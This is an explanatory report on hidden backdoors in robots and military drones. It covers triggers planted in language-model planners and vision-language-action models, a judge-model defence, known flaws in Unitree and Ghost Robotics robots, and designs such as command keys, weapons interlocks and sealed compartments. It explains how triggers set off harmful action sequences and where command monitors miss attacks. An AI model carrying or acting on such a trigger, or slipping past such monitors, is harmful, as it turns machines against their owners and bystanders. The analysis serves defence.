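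The model's weights were clean throughout this experiment. The secret rule was in the instructions, which makes the remedy easier because instructions are text, and an army could insist on reading all of it. Obidov and colleagues propose, but did not test, that the platforms hosting such services scan the instructions for suspicious conditions, and that owners watch for odd movement patterns or regularly clear the robot's memory.

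The Binghamton group has tested a defence, but against a different attack. In *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), a second language model judges the robot's plan before the robot carries it out. It checks each action in turn, using an updated description of the relevant objects. This is meant to catch harm spread over several innocent-looking steps, such as putting medicine in a cardboard box and later throwing the box away. The check doesn't require knowing what the trigger is, or even whether there is one, because it covers only what the robot is about to do.

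Altaweel and colleagues inserted harmful steps into ordinary household plans rather than using plans from a planner that MuTRAP had compromised. The table gives their results for three of the six judges. Recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge caught, and precision is the share of plans it flagged that were harmful.

| Judge | Recall, whole plan at once | Recall, step by step | Precision, whole plan at once | Precision, step by step |
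|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.940 | 0.924 | 0.902 | 0.807 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.855 | 0.856 | 0.963 | 0.754 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.955 | 0.946 | 0.929 | 0.689 |

For the stronger judges, the step-by-step method caught no more harmful plans and raised many more false alarms, such as treating a walk towards a rubbish bin as a threat. It did help the three weaker judges, which missed between a fifth and a half of the harmful plans when they read each plan in one go. In a working robot, almost every alarm would be false, because harmful plans would be very rare, whereas they were common in the test set. Newer models would probably judge better than these.

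A judge of this kind also needs a written plan to read, and vision-language-action models don't necessarily write one. They turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. *TrapVLA* (2026) describes a backdoor for such models: a trigger hidden in the text of the instruction makes the robot fail in a way the attacker chose in advance.

### From laboratory robots to weapons

Many fielded weapons that use AI carry a small, specialised image recogniser and no language model, so the oldest of these experiments, on the street-sign network, is the most relevant to them. That network did much the same job as a drone's target recogniser, which finds objects in a camera image and sorts them into a few types. A supplier that trained a target recogniser could probably make it overlook vehicles with a particular marking, and an ordinary acceptance test would be unlikely to reveal this.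 But no one appears to have published an experiment on a recogniser taken from a fielded weapon.

The success rate would probably be lower in the field. A drone's camera records its target from far away, at changing angles and through dust or smoke, and a painted marking may not show up at all on a thermal camera. How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. A marking that protected a tank from half the drones sent against it would be very useful, even though a 50% success rate looks poor in a research paper. Disabling a whole army's drones at once would require a far more reliable backdoor.

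A backdoor in a recogniser's weights can also only change the recogniser's output. It can make the recogniser miss a vehicle or label a friendly one as hostile, which in an autonomous weapon system could lead to an attack on the owner's own troops. It cannot by itself open a radio link or let an outsider steer. It is therefore poorly suited to remote takeover, but it works even on a drone with no antenna, because the trigger arrives through the camera.

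An attacker can do more with a backdoor in a language-model planner, because the trigger can set off a whole sequence of actions. The attacker still has to get the trigger to the robot. Anyone who can add a word to an operator's command could often just send a harmful command instead. A trigger word is therefore most useful when the planner would refuse the harmful command, or when the attacker can get an unsuspecting operator to use the word. A trigger in the robot's surroundings or its own history doesn't need to be in the operator's command at all. These attacks will matter more for weapons if armies put language models in charge of planning.

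Altaweel and colleagues' defence would be hard to transfer to armed robots. Their judge can treat a knife moving towards a hand as harmful in any kitchen, but an armed robot is supposed to do harm. Huang and colleagues point out that even "move forward" is safe or catastrophic depending on where the robot stands. A judge for an armed robot would need information about its current orders and the locations of friendly troops and civilians. The judge would also have to come from someone other than the planner's supplier.

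Retraining may matter more in war than in the laboratory, because recognisers need new training images whenever the enemy changes its vehicles or camouflage. The results with Swedish signs suggest that each round of retraining on clean images would weaken a backdoor somewhat. But if the supplier does the retraining, it can put the backdoor back each time and deliver it through the update channel. An army that trains its own recogniser from scratch gets rid of anything the supplier hid in the old weights, though poisoned training images could still introduce a new backdoor.

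## What has been found in real robots and weapons?

The publicly known cases of hidden control in real equipment involve ordinary software and hardware, not trained models. The best-known case in a robot is an undocumented tunnel in the Go1, which Unitree released in 2021. Security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported the tunnel in March 2025.

### The tunnel in the Unitree Go1

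A tunnel is a private connection that gets past the router and firewall that normally keep outsiders off a local network. Unitree used CloudSail, a commercial remote-management service developed by another Chinese company, Zhexi Technology. The tunnel software started whenever the robot did and became active once it detected an internet connection, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs*. Anyone with the service's management key could list the connected robots and open a tunnel to any of them.

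An intruder could then watch the live camera feed and use the robot's control page without logging in. The robot's main computer required a login, but Unitree shipped the robots with a default one that worked unless the owner had changed it. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), the advisory from the Texas hackers' group that helped publish the case, adds that an intruder could go on to attack other devices on the owner's network. A Go1 kept in an army barracks could therefore have put the barracks' computers at risk too.

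Unitree could use the tunnel, and so could the company that ran the service and anyone else who got the key. Makris and Finisterre recovered a working key and tried it on each other's robots, as Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* reports. With the key, they could also see that 1,919 robots had connected to the service at some point, though only two were still active. Most had Chinese internet addresses, but CyberInsider's *Remote Access Backdoor Discovered in Chinese Robot Dog Unitree Go1* reports that the researchers traced others to MIT, Princeton and other universities outside China, and that some had connected through Starlink.

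The public catalogue of known flaws lists the tunnel as "hidden functionality". The entry, reproduced in GCVE's *Unitree Go1 Robot Dog Backdoor Control Channel* (2025), gives the technical impact as "total" but rates the flaw medium, at 6.6 out of 10, although Axios called it critical. The score is fairly low because an attacker needs the key first. This hinders a stranger but not the supplier, so the score is of little use to an army worried about its supplier.

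According to AHA!'s timeline, Unitree received a report over Twitter of a suspected backdoor in December 2023. The key still worked in March 2025, when the researchers published their findings. They emailed the company a day later, and Unitree then cancelled the key within about two days. AHA! advised owners to disable the tunnel software anyway, because Unitree could issue another key.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House of Representatives' select committee on China, told Axios that the tunnel was "an intentional and dangerous breach of our national security". In May 2025 he and 15 colleagues from both parties asked three federal agencies to investigate Unitree. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth, Secretary Lutnick, and Chairman Carr* (2025), they described remote access as perhaps the most urgent risk. They also cited Unitree's state funding and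 a rifle-carrying Unitree robot in a Chinese-Cambodian military exercise in 2024. They wrote that American police forces, prisons and defence installations had used the company's robots.

The letter overstated one finding by citing 1,900 connected robots without mentioning that nearly all were no longer active. In December 2025 Moolenaar and other committee chairmen asked the Pentagon to list Unitree as a Chinese military company, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar, Crawford Lead Letter Asking Pentagon to List Deepseek, Gotion* (2025). In 2026 members of Congress introduced a bill that could keep such robots out of the country.

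Unitree replied that the tunnel was a vulnerability and not a backdoor. In a statement reprinted in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, the company said hackers had illegally obtained the management key, which the outside tunnel provider issued and stored. It said the tunnel was for demonstrating remote control to customers, and that the Go1 stayed offline unless its owner connected it. Unitree also said it had changed the key on 24 March, shut the service down on 29 March, and never used this system in its later models.

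A stolen key explains how an outsider could get in, but not why every Go1 carried the tunnel. Unitree also argued that it had hidden nothing, because owners could log in to the robot and see the tunnel's files. But few buyers would search a robot dog's start-up software, and seeing a file does not reveal what it allows. The company also cited a service agreement on the tunnel's website that mentioned security risks, but owners who had never heard of the service could hardly have agreed to its terms. CyberInsider describes the site as a defunct Chinese-language page that hinted at a planned commercial service.

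The tunnel meets all four tests for a backdoor because Unitree installed it on purpose, did not tell buyers, did not get their permission and could use it. The tests do not require that the company meant any harm.

Unitree's intentions are still unknown. Makris told Axios that he could not say whether the company wanted to spy on customers or whether this was "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming". An abandoned remote-control product for the Chinese market would explain the website and, if Unitree loaded the same software on every unit, why robots abroad joined the network. In *Import AI 408*, Clark considers it equally unclear whether the Chinese state asked for the tunnel. No public evidence shows that it did, or that anyone used the tunnel against a customer. Unitree said that hackers had altered data on users' machines, but its statement names no victims and may only describe the researchers'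 own tests.

### Bluetooth flaws that anyone nearby could use

Unitree's later robots had a different flaw, in the Bluetooth function that owners use to set up Wi-Fi. In September 2025 Makris and Finisterre disclosed that anyone within Bluetooth range could use this function to take complete control of the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. The robots checked who was connecting, but the check relied on keys built into their firmware, and Makris had already published those keys. As IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* explains, once an attacker passed this check, the robot would run commands disguised as Wi-Fi details.

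A compromised robot could also search for other Unitree robots nearby and attack them in the same way, so the attack could spread from robot to robot without human help. The researchers' published demonstration only rebooted a robot, but Makris warned that an attacker could install a program that stole data and blocked firmware updates. Cancelling one key had cut off intruders from every Go1, but fixing this flaw required updating each robot separately.

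Makris and Finisterre had told Unitree about the flaw in May 2025, but the company stopped answering them in July. On 29 September, nine days after they went public, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes. Makris wondered whether such flaws were deliberate or the result of sloppy development, and called both possibilities "equally bad". They may be equally bad for an owner whose robot is open to attack, but they are different accusations, and the evidence supports only sloppy development.

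The Wi-Fi set-up function was a normal, disclosed feature that owners needed. The robot did not properly check what it received through this function, which is a common programming mistake. NVD's *CVE-2025-35027*, the US government's record of the case, lists the flaw as a command-injection vulnerability in firmware that the four models share. It would also have been an odd backdoor for Unitree, because it worked only at close range and anyone nearby could use it, while the company could already reach any internet-connected robot through its update channel. An employee acting alone might have wanted something this deniable, and the code cannot rule that out, but nobody has produced evidence of it. Unitree's slow response does not make the flaw a backdoor either, unless someone there left it open in order to use it.

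A year later, in August 2026, Olivier Laflamme published two ways to take control of the G1 EDU, a separate version of the humanoid. One of them began over Bluetooth, through the same set-up function. Unitree's cloud service would give a robot's secret key to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking that they owned the robot, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). With that key, Laflamme could reach a memory error in the Wi-Fi software and take over the computer that moves the robot. He also tested whether the attack could pass from one G1 to another, but he used only two robots in one room, which is thin evidence for how it would behave in a large fleet, where robots may be far apart, switched off or running different firmware.

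Unitree handled this case better. It added the missing ownership check in July, before Laflamme published, and released firmware on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack. Laflamme has not tested the new firmware, but he praised the security team's quick response and received $6,700 in rewards, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

A flaw in the update channel could matter more than either Bluetooth attack. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* records that an unauthorised person could alter Unitree's firmware updates and the robots would still accept them as genuine. The problem appeared to affect every model on sale in February 2026. At that time there was no publicly known way to install such an update on a robot without its owner's knowledge, so an attacker had to trick the owner or find a second flaw.

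### What the G1 sends to its maker

Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot-security company Alias Robotics, took apart a G1 humanoid robot and examined its software and internet traffic. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), he reports that the robot connected to outside servers within seconds of starting and sent them a status report every five minutes. He found no way for the owner to consent or opt out. He read the reports by intercepting them on the robot before it encrypted them.

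The paper's abstract lists audio and visual data among what the robot transmits, but the captured messages that Mayoral-Vilches describes contained battery readings, temperatures, joint positions, the robot's orientation, memory use and a list of running programs. The small amount of traffic also makes video unlikely. In ten minutes the robot sent 187,378 bytes to one server and 27,301 to another, or about 360 bytes a second in total. Even poor video needs roughly a hundred times as much. The paper also gives a rate of about one megabit per second for the first server, but at that rate the robot would have sent about 77 megabytes in ten minutes instead of 0.2.

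The paper documents only transmissions of status data, but the robot has the means to send more. Mayoral-Vilches found that its microphones fed a continuous internal audio stream and that its software included a library for sending video to the cloud. The robot might also behave differently at other times or on command. Still, the paper's conclusion that using a G1 amounts to installing a foreign intelligence platform goes well beyond this evidence, and Mayoral-Vilches runs a business that sells protection against such threats.

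Unitree's account fits the captured messages fairly well. The company said its robots are offline by default and, once the owner connects them, send only basic data such as serial numbers and health status to servers in Singapore or the customer's region, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025). The servers' location is less certain. Mayoral-Vilches places them in China, and according to the congressional letter, Unitree's own privacy policy says user data is stored there. The G1's configuration file lists one server address for China and another for everywhere else, which is consistent with Unitree's claim but doesn't show where the second server is.

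Even status data would be sensitive in a war, because it could show an enemy how many robots a unit has, how often they run and when their batteries are low. The update program is a more direct danger, since it also keeps a connection open and can receive commands. Unitree advertises updates over the internet, so this channel is not hidden, but a military owner who leaves it open risks its misuse by Unitree or by anyone who breaks into Unitree's servers.

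Mayoral-Vilches also ran an AI hacking agent on the robot to see whether it could attack those servers. The agent found a private key that any program on the robot could read and listed possible attacks. The servers rejected or dropped every connection whose outcome the paper reports, and the agent did not tamper with anything. The experiment shows that a robot can be useful for reconnaissance, but not that an attacker could use one to take over Unitree's fleet.

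Despite its warnings, the paper calls the security of Unitree's G1 probably the most elaborate yet seen in a commercial robot, and grades it B+ in one place and B in its conclusion. Buyers of other robots should therefore worry that theirs are less well protected. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are cheap and easy to buy, so the long list of Unitree flaws partly reflects how much its robots have been studied.

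### A robot dog that armies use

Researchers have also found flaws in the Vision 60, a robot dog made by the American company Ghost Robotics and used by armed forces. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, described three. The most serious was that the robot and its control tablet exchanged messages without encryption or any proof of identity. An attacker could record genuine traffic, imitate the tablet and send the robot any valid command, which INCIBE called "unauthorised full control". The operator can connect over Wi-Fi or the mobile phone network, so the attacker might not have to be close by.

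INCIBE's second notice (2026), published in July, reports three more flaws. The first let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi open its administration page without a password, watch the cameras, steer the robot and trigger the emergency stop. The second let an intruder with a modified app join a session while the real operator was using the robot. The third let an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control.

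These are the most relevant public findings for a military buyer, because soldiers already use this robot and an attacker could drive it. All six are vulnerabilities, and nothing in the notices suggests that Ghost Robotics put them there for its own use. INCIBE recorded no exploitation of any of them. Armed forces may also run different software or add their own encryption to the radio link. But neither notice reported a fix, so an army with an unmodified robot would have to keep it on an isolated, closely guarded network.

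Such flaws are common, so finding one in a robot is weak evidence that someone planted it. On 2 December 2026, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference launched a database of publicly known weaknesses in robots, drones and related AI software. The group's first analysis included 255 flaws specific to robots, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. Attackers could use 167 of them over a network without a login or any action by the user, and only 127 had a confirmed fix. A hostile supplier may therefore not need to build a backdoor, because it could simply be slow to fix flaws it knows about.

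### Proven sabotage in other military equipment

The strongest evidence that a supplier can betray armies for decades is the case of Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than a hundred countries. In February 2020 The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF, drawing on internal histories from the CIA and West German intelligence, reported that the two services had secretly bought the company in 1970. They had its machines weakened so that American and German codebreakers could read customers' messages. The Germans left in the 1990s and the CIA stayed until 2018. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later concluded that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known since 1993.

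In the Crypto AG case, unlike the Go1 case, the public has the owners' own account of what they intended. Most of the firm's employees did not know whom they were working for. Customers had reason to be suspicious by 1992, when Iran arrested one of the firm's salesmen, yet many kept buying. The backdoor let the owners read messages but not command anything. That made it easy to keep secret, because a customer whose messages are being read notices nothing unusual about the machine.

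The exploding pagers of 2024 are a documented case of the opposite kind, in which using the hidden function revealed it at once. Thousands of pagers issued by the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah exploded on 17 September, and its walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The explosions killed dozens of people, including children, and injured around 3,000. Israel had hidden explosives in the devices before Hezbollah received them, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu acknowledged that November that he had approved the operation. In backdoor terms, a radio message was the trigger and the explosion was the payload. Hezbollah had chosen pagers because it thought them safer than phones, and its members carried the altered ones for months without discovering the explosives. But the attackers could only destroy the devices, and could not have used the method to make a robot drive somewhere or fire at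 someone.

Evidence from the war in Ukraine is more mixed. Of the two attacks on drone-firmware servers, the developers of Russia's "1001" firmware admitted one, while the other remains a Ukrainian claim. In February 2025 Russian state media and military bloggers reported that headsets for drone pilots had arrived with explosives inside that went off when soldiers switched them on. Later that year Russian accounts described Ukrainian drones carrying malware that damaged the computers of troops who captured and examined them. Both stories are plausible because each side constantly captures and reuses the other's equipment, but they come mostly from Russian sources and should be treated as allegations. All four incidents, if true, were sabotage or disruption, and none involved one side taking command of the other's armed robots through a hidden channel.

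### No public case of a developer commanding an armed robot

There is no public case in which a developer used a backdoor to command an armed robot against its owner's wishes. There are almost no public reports of less extreme incidents either. A review of humanoid-robot security by Surve and colleagues, which Mayoral-Vilches quotes, found that "no major, publicly documented cyberattacks have targeted humanoids to date". The flaw catalogue's entry for the Go1 records a proof of concept but no actual attack.

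The lack of known incidents is stronger evidence that none has happened if an incident would probably have become public. Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts by giving a 10% chance that a developer has done this at least once. Hearing of no incidents should lower that estimate to about 7% if an incident had a one-in-three chance of becoming public by now, and to about 1% if it had a nine-in-ten chance.

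The higher figure is probably closer for a large takeover. Dozens of robots attacking their own side would leave wounded witnesses, wreckage and video, and the enemy would have good reason to publicize it. A single misdirected robot could go unexplained, because its crew might blame jamming, a software fault or their own mistake. If the army discovered the truth, it would probably keep quiet to avoid alarming its troops or warning the culprit. There have also been few opportunities so far, because most ground robots in Ukraine carry supplies.

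The lack of public reports is even weaker evidence against backdoors that nobody has used yet. Crypto AG's backdoor stayed officially secret for half a century even while it was in use. Independent researchers found the Go1's tunnel because they could buy a robot dog for a few thousand dollars and take it apart at home. Very few of them can do that with an armed robot, and those who examine one for an army seldom publish what they find.

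## What would it take to take over a whole fleet, and which designs prevent it?

Taking over an army's robots to use them is harder than disabling them, because the attacker needs hundreds of machines to obey, keep working and keep fighting until the attacker's goal is met.

### Four outcomes, from easiest to hardest

Disabling robots is the easiest attack, because a robot can fail in many ways and the attacker needs only one. Oleg Shakirov, a Russian cybersecurity expert, believes the hackers who disrupted Russia's "1001" drone firmware broke into the server that sends updates to operators' terminals, according to SC Media. They apparently didn't alter the firmware itself. Ukraine's military intelligence service says its own attack also shut down a "friend or foe" identification system, leaving Russian forces without access to their drones, Kyiv Post reported.

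Degrading machines unnoticed is harder, because they have to keep working well enough that nobody investigates. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes how someone who controls the operator's station could do it using only valid commands. In PX4, a widely used autopilot program, some flight settings are acceptable individually but together make a drone so unstable that a gust of wind can bring it down, and the crew would probably blame the wind. An army that expects heavy losses might not notice losing one extra drone in twenty this way.

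Misdirecting a machine means making it go somewhere or attack something its owner did not intend, without controlling it directly. A recogniser that labels friendly vehicles as hostile would do this, as would false satellite-navigation signals. In 2012 Todd Humphreys and a team from the University of Texas used such signals to commandeer a civilian drone. This was the first unequivocal demonstration that it could be done, according to UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV*. Civilian GPS signals carry no encryption or proof of origin, so a receiver can't tell a good forgery from a real signal.

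Commanding machines for a purpose is the hardest, because the attacker has to keep giving orders that the machines carry out. The closest public example at fleet scale involves vacuum cleaners. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer a new DJI robot vacuum with a game controller and extracted the digital token that proved he owned it. DJI's servers accepted the token as proof that he owned nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, Lichtenberg (2026) reports. According to a post reproduced in Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (2026), the number was above 10,000 and the flaw gave control of the vacuums' movements, microphones and cameras. DJI fixed the flaw in February 2026.

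This was a vulnerability, not a backdoor, and Azdoufal found it by accident. But it shows how little an attacker needs to take over a fleet that gets its commands from the manufacturer's servers. The vacuums accepted the commands because they came by the normal route.

### Iran's capture of an American drone

The best-known claim that outsiders took over a military drone is still disputed. In December 2011 Iran displayed an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth drone that the CIA had been flying, with little visible damage. An Iranian engineer working on the captured aircraft told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, that Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's communications, which forced it onto autopilot. He said they then fed it false GPS positions, so it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its base in Afghanistan. According to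 him, the two places were at almost the same altitude, but an error of a few metres damaged the drone's underside.

Some of this fits what others have said about the aircraft. Dawn reported that the RQ-170 is programmed to fly back to base if it loses its data link. Robert Densmore, a former US Navy electronic-warfare specialist, told the Monitor that even military GPS was "very susceptible" to manipulation. The drone's intact condition also needs explaining, since an aircraft that falls from high altitude usually breaks apart.

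American officials blamed a malfunction, and one told Fox News (2011) that the hijacking claim was "ludicrous". They had an interest in denying it, but independent experts doubted it too. Humphreys found the claim incredible because the drone probably had access to encrypted military GPS signals, according to WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs*. American engineers objected that the RQ-170 navigates mainly by measuring its own movements, which a false radio signal cannot alter. The legal scholar Goldsmith (2011), in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?*, doubted the story because it rested on one unnamed engineer.

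Jamming followed by a failed attempt to fly home would explain most of the same facts without forged GPS signals, and so would a malfunction that left the drone gliding. Nobody outside the two governments has the evidence to decide between these explanations. Even if the engineer's account is true, Iran misdirected one aircraft and did not command it. The engineer said the team never had to break into the control link, so they could not have sent the drone on a mission of their own. They also didn't need a backdoor, because they could exploit the drone's openly designed response to a lost signal.

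### What command requires

To take over a fleet and use it, an attacker needs a signal that reaches the robots, orders they will accept, and software shared by enough of them that one method works across the fleet. The robots also need working weapons, ammunition and charged batteries, and the attacker needs enough time to act before the operators react. The owner can try to deny the attacker each of these.

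| What the attacker needs | Design that denies it | How the design can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A signal that reaches the robots | No direct connection to the supplier | The trigger is already on board |
| Orders the robots accept | Command keys held by the military | The backdoor is in the software that checks the keys |
| The same software across the fleet | Staged updates | The backdoor stays dormant until every robot has it |
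| Working weapons and supplies | A separately built weapons interlock, and approval by more than one person | The robot rams people, or shows its crew false video |
| Time before operators react | A physical disconnect | Nobody can get to the switch |

An army can cut the supplier's connection to its robots and still update them if the supplier delivers each update to a military server and the army's own staff test and install it. This would stop a supplier from opening a tunnel like the Go1's at will. The army also has to close the robots' short-range links, since an attack using the Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's later robots could have spread from one robot to the next without the internet. For those robots, Mayoral-Vilches recommended isolated Wi-Fi networks and no Bluetooth, but told IEEE Spectrum that an owner would have to hack the robot "to secure it for real". The army can't control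 other links, such as a satellite service run by a private company.

Command keys work like the keys used to sign software updates. The army generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one in its own equipment and stores the public one in each robot. The army signs every order with the private key, and the robot checks the signature with the public key. An enemy who captures a robot gets only the public key, which can't sign anything. The supplier can't sign orders either. If DJI's vacuums had required a signature from their owners, the mistake on DJI's servers would not have let Azdoufal steer them. But if the supplier also wrote the program that checks the signatures, it could have included an exception for its own orders. The army should put the check in a small separate component that it builds or examines.

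Staged updates send new software to a few robots, then to a few dozen, and to the rest only after a waiting period. This works well against an update that causes trouble at once, but does little against a backdoor like the one in SolarWinds' software, which did almost nothing on most customers' machines. A stronger version would also keep part of the fleet on an older release at all times. If a quarter of the robots were one version behind, a newly inserted backdoor would miss them, although they would also lack the latest security fixes.

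### The lock on a nuclear weapon

The United States faced a similar problem with the nuclear weapons it stationed in Europe. Around 1960, American inspectors found an allied aircraft on a runway with live American nuclear weapons on board and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine, who planned to shoot the pilot if the aircraft left without permission. Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist with the inspectors, told the sentry to shoot the bomb instead.

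A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. An early version was only a combination lock for the Jupiter missiles in Europe. It guarded against deliberate misuse but not against tampering or sabotage, according to a memo held by the National Security Archive (1962). Designers later buried the lock deep inside the weapon, so that anyone who tried to bypass it would ruin the weapon. They also made some versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes.

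Someone who has a weapon with such a lock cannot fire it without the code, as a declassified government paper on The President and the Bomb explains. Operators must also enter two different codes at the same time or close together, so no single person can arm the weapon, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive.

Much of this would work for armed robots. The American locks mainly had to keep out soldiers, allies and thieves, and the government's own weapons laboratories could design them. But a robot's lock also has to keep out the company that made the robot, so that company should not design the lock, hold its codes or write the software that runs it.

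These locks are harder to use on attack drones, because a nuclear weapon sits unused for decades while a drone may be launched within minutes of a request. A robot under heavy jamming would also have trouble receiving a code. The US Navy left most of its nuclear weapons at sea without locks, partly because submarines are hard to reach by radio, and relied on procedures that required many of the crew to take part. Even with nuclear weapons, the armed forces were slow to accept the locks. In 1974, when two NATO members were close to war, the US defence secretary learned that many of the smaller weapons still had none. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later said that the unlock code at American missile silos had for years been eight zeros, which the Air Force denies. Crews in combat would have far more reason than missile officers to bypass a lock that slowed them down.

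### A separate lock between the computer and the gun

DoD (2021), a safety guide for buyers of uncrewed systems, is a partial equivalent for robots. It recommends that a weapon fire only after receiving two independent messages in the right order, one to arm it and one to fire it. Each message should result from a separate action by whoever is in control, and both should not originate on the robot. The firing circuit should have no power until someone intends to shoot, and no AI function should be able to subvert the safety features for arming. Crews should load and power the weapons as late as possible.

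A component that enforces these rules is called an interlock. If a different company builds it, an attacker using a backdoor in the robot's main software can aim the gun but not fire it. If the main software and the interlock each have an independent 5% chance of containing a usable backdoor, the chance that both do is 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400.

The guide is mainly about accidents. It lists takeover among the cyber threats to design against, but its wording leaves a large gap for a deliberate attacker. It defines the "control entity" that sends the messages as either a human or authorised software, so one program could send both messages, as could one person pressing two buttons. Requiring two messages protects against a short circuit or a slip of the hand, but the messages would have to come from two people using separately built equipment to protect against a corrupt operator or a compromised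 control station. The guide also describes its rules as advice that should influence designs without dictating them.

Human approval is a weak safeguard if the operator has no time to think. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a minimum time for each decision, because an operator with less than a few seconds can end up approving requests without judging them. The proposal would let commanders waive this rule and would exempt defensive systems that have to react at once. Those exemptions are hard to avoid, since a weapon that shoots down missiles is useless if it waits, but they also give an attacker a reason to fake an emergency. The Pentagon guide warns that a false radar image could make a defensive weapon fire if nothing has isolated its power.

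Requiring two people to approve every drone strike would be very expensive for an army that launches thousands of drones a day. The army could instead require two people only for orders that go to many robots at once. Ordinary crews seldom need to send such orders, but an attacker would need them to take over a whole fleet.

No interlock can verify that the video the operators relied on was genuine. A compromised robot could show them an enemy vehicle while pointing its gun at a friendly one. It could also drive into people without firing. If the robot is a flying bomb, the interlock has to control the detonator.

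### Keeping a backdoor in its compartment

An army can also assume that some component is hostile and design the robot so that the component can't affect much else. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the best test of this idea and describes the results in *HACMS*. A team of friendly hackers quickly got into the computer system of Boeing's uncrewed Little Bird helicopter, which Boeing's engineers had been confident was immune to cyberattack. From there the hackers got into the flight-control computer, which gave them control of the whole aircraft.

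Another team then divided the helicopter's software into sealed compartments. They used code mathematically proven to meet its specification, and a small kernel called seL4 that keeps the compartments apart. The hackers had six weeks to break in and failed. DARPA then gave them the compartment that ran the camera, and they still couldn't get out of it or disrupt anything else. They failed again while the helicopter was in the air with two test pilots aboard.

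The camera test is close to a real attack through a backdoor planted by a camera supplier. It is strong evidence because it combines a proof with an attack by people who were trying hard. However, DARPA was judging its own programme, and the hackers had weeks, while a hostile state might have years. The proof also holds only if the processor works correctly, so it doesn't protect against a backdoor in the chip.

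Compartments help only if the backdoor is outside the software that controls the robot. They can confine a backdoor in the camera software to the camera, but a backdoor in the flight-control software can already control the aircraft. Compartments therefore reduce the number of suppliers that an army has to trust, perhaps from dozens to a few. They also can't stop a harmful order that arrives in the proper form from a compromised operator station. For example, an attacker could order a drone to open its parachute while climbing, and one common autopilot program did not check whether that was safe.

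To deal with such orders, Amorim and colleagues combined the compartments with a monitor that checks every command against a set of rules before it reaches the flight controller. The compartments keep an attacker from bypassing the monitor, which blocks commands that would endanger the drone. The researchers built this system for existing autopilot programs and ran it in a simulated computer environment. The rules cover the order of commands, the permitted settings and the conditions for using each function. They would stop the parachute from opening at the wrong time, but would probably allow a well-formed command to fly safely to the wrong target. Catching that command would require checking the robot's plans, as PROTEA does.

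Few drones have such protection, partly because seL4 is hard to use and lacks basics such as a file system. Amorim and colleagues note that a high-security autopilot from the same DARPA programme was never widely adopted. Adding compartments to existing software may be more practical. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes how Collins Aerospace ran its unmodified software for coordinating several drones inside a sealed compartment. Each aircraft runs the same coordination software, so a backdoor in it would be on all of them. So far Collins has done this only in a simulated surveillance mission, with part of the software still outside the compartment.

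### A fleet of 1,000 robots

Suppose an army has 1,000 robots and an attacker can reach 40% of them. The rest are switched off, out of range or jammed. If all 1,000 robots run the same software stack, meaning every program from the operating system up, one backdoor exposes 400 robots. If the army divides the fleet equally among four independent stacks, one backdoor exposes 100.

However, four stacks give attackers four targets instead of one. If each has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised rises from 5% to 18.5% (1 − 0.95⁴), but the chance that all four are compromised is only about 6 in a million (0.05⁴). The table gives the chance of each result.

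| Robots the attacker can reach | One shared stack | Four independent stacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 81.5% |
| 100 | — | 17.1% |
| 200 | — | 1.4% |
| 300 | — | 0.05% |
| 400 | 5% | 0.0006% |

The average loss is 20 robots in both cases. Using several stacks makes it more likely that some robots are lost but less likely that all are, so it helps only if losing 400 robots at once is more than four times as bad as losing 100. That is probably true of an attack on the army's own troops, because the other 300 robots could help stop the first 100. It may not be true of spying, since one compromised robot in the right barracks could be enough. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers, but also warns that control of a fraction of a country's forces might be enough to seize power.

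Four stacks also take more work to examine. If the army had to spread the same inspectors across all four, and each stack's chance of compromise rose to 8%, the average loss would rise from 20 robots to 32. The chance of losing all four stacks would still be only about 41 in a million.

One shared library can undo most of this. Suppose all four stacks use the same library to read incoming messages, and it has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor that gives control of the robot. The chance of total compromise is then slightly over 1%, about 1,600 times what it was without the shared library. If the library is as likely to be compromised as a whole stack, at 5%, the army has paid for four stacks but is no safer from total compromise than it was with one.

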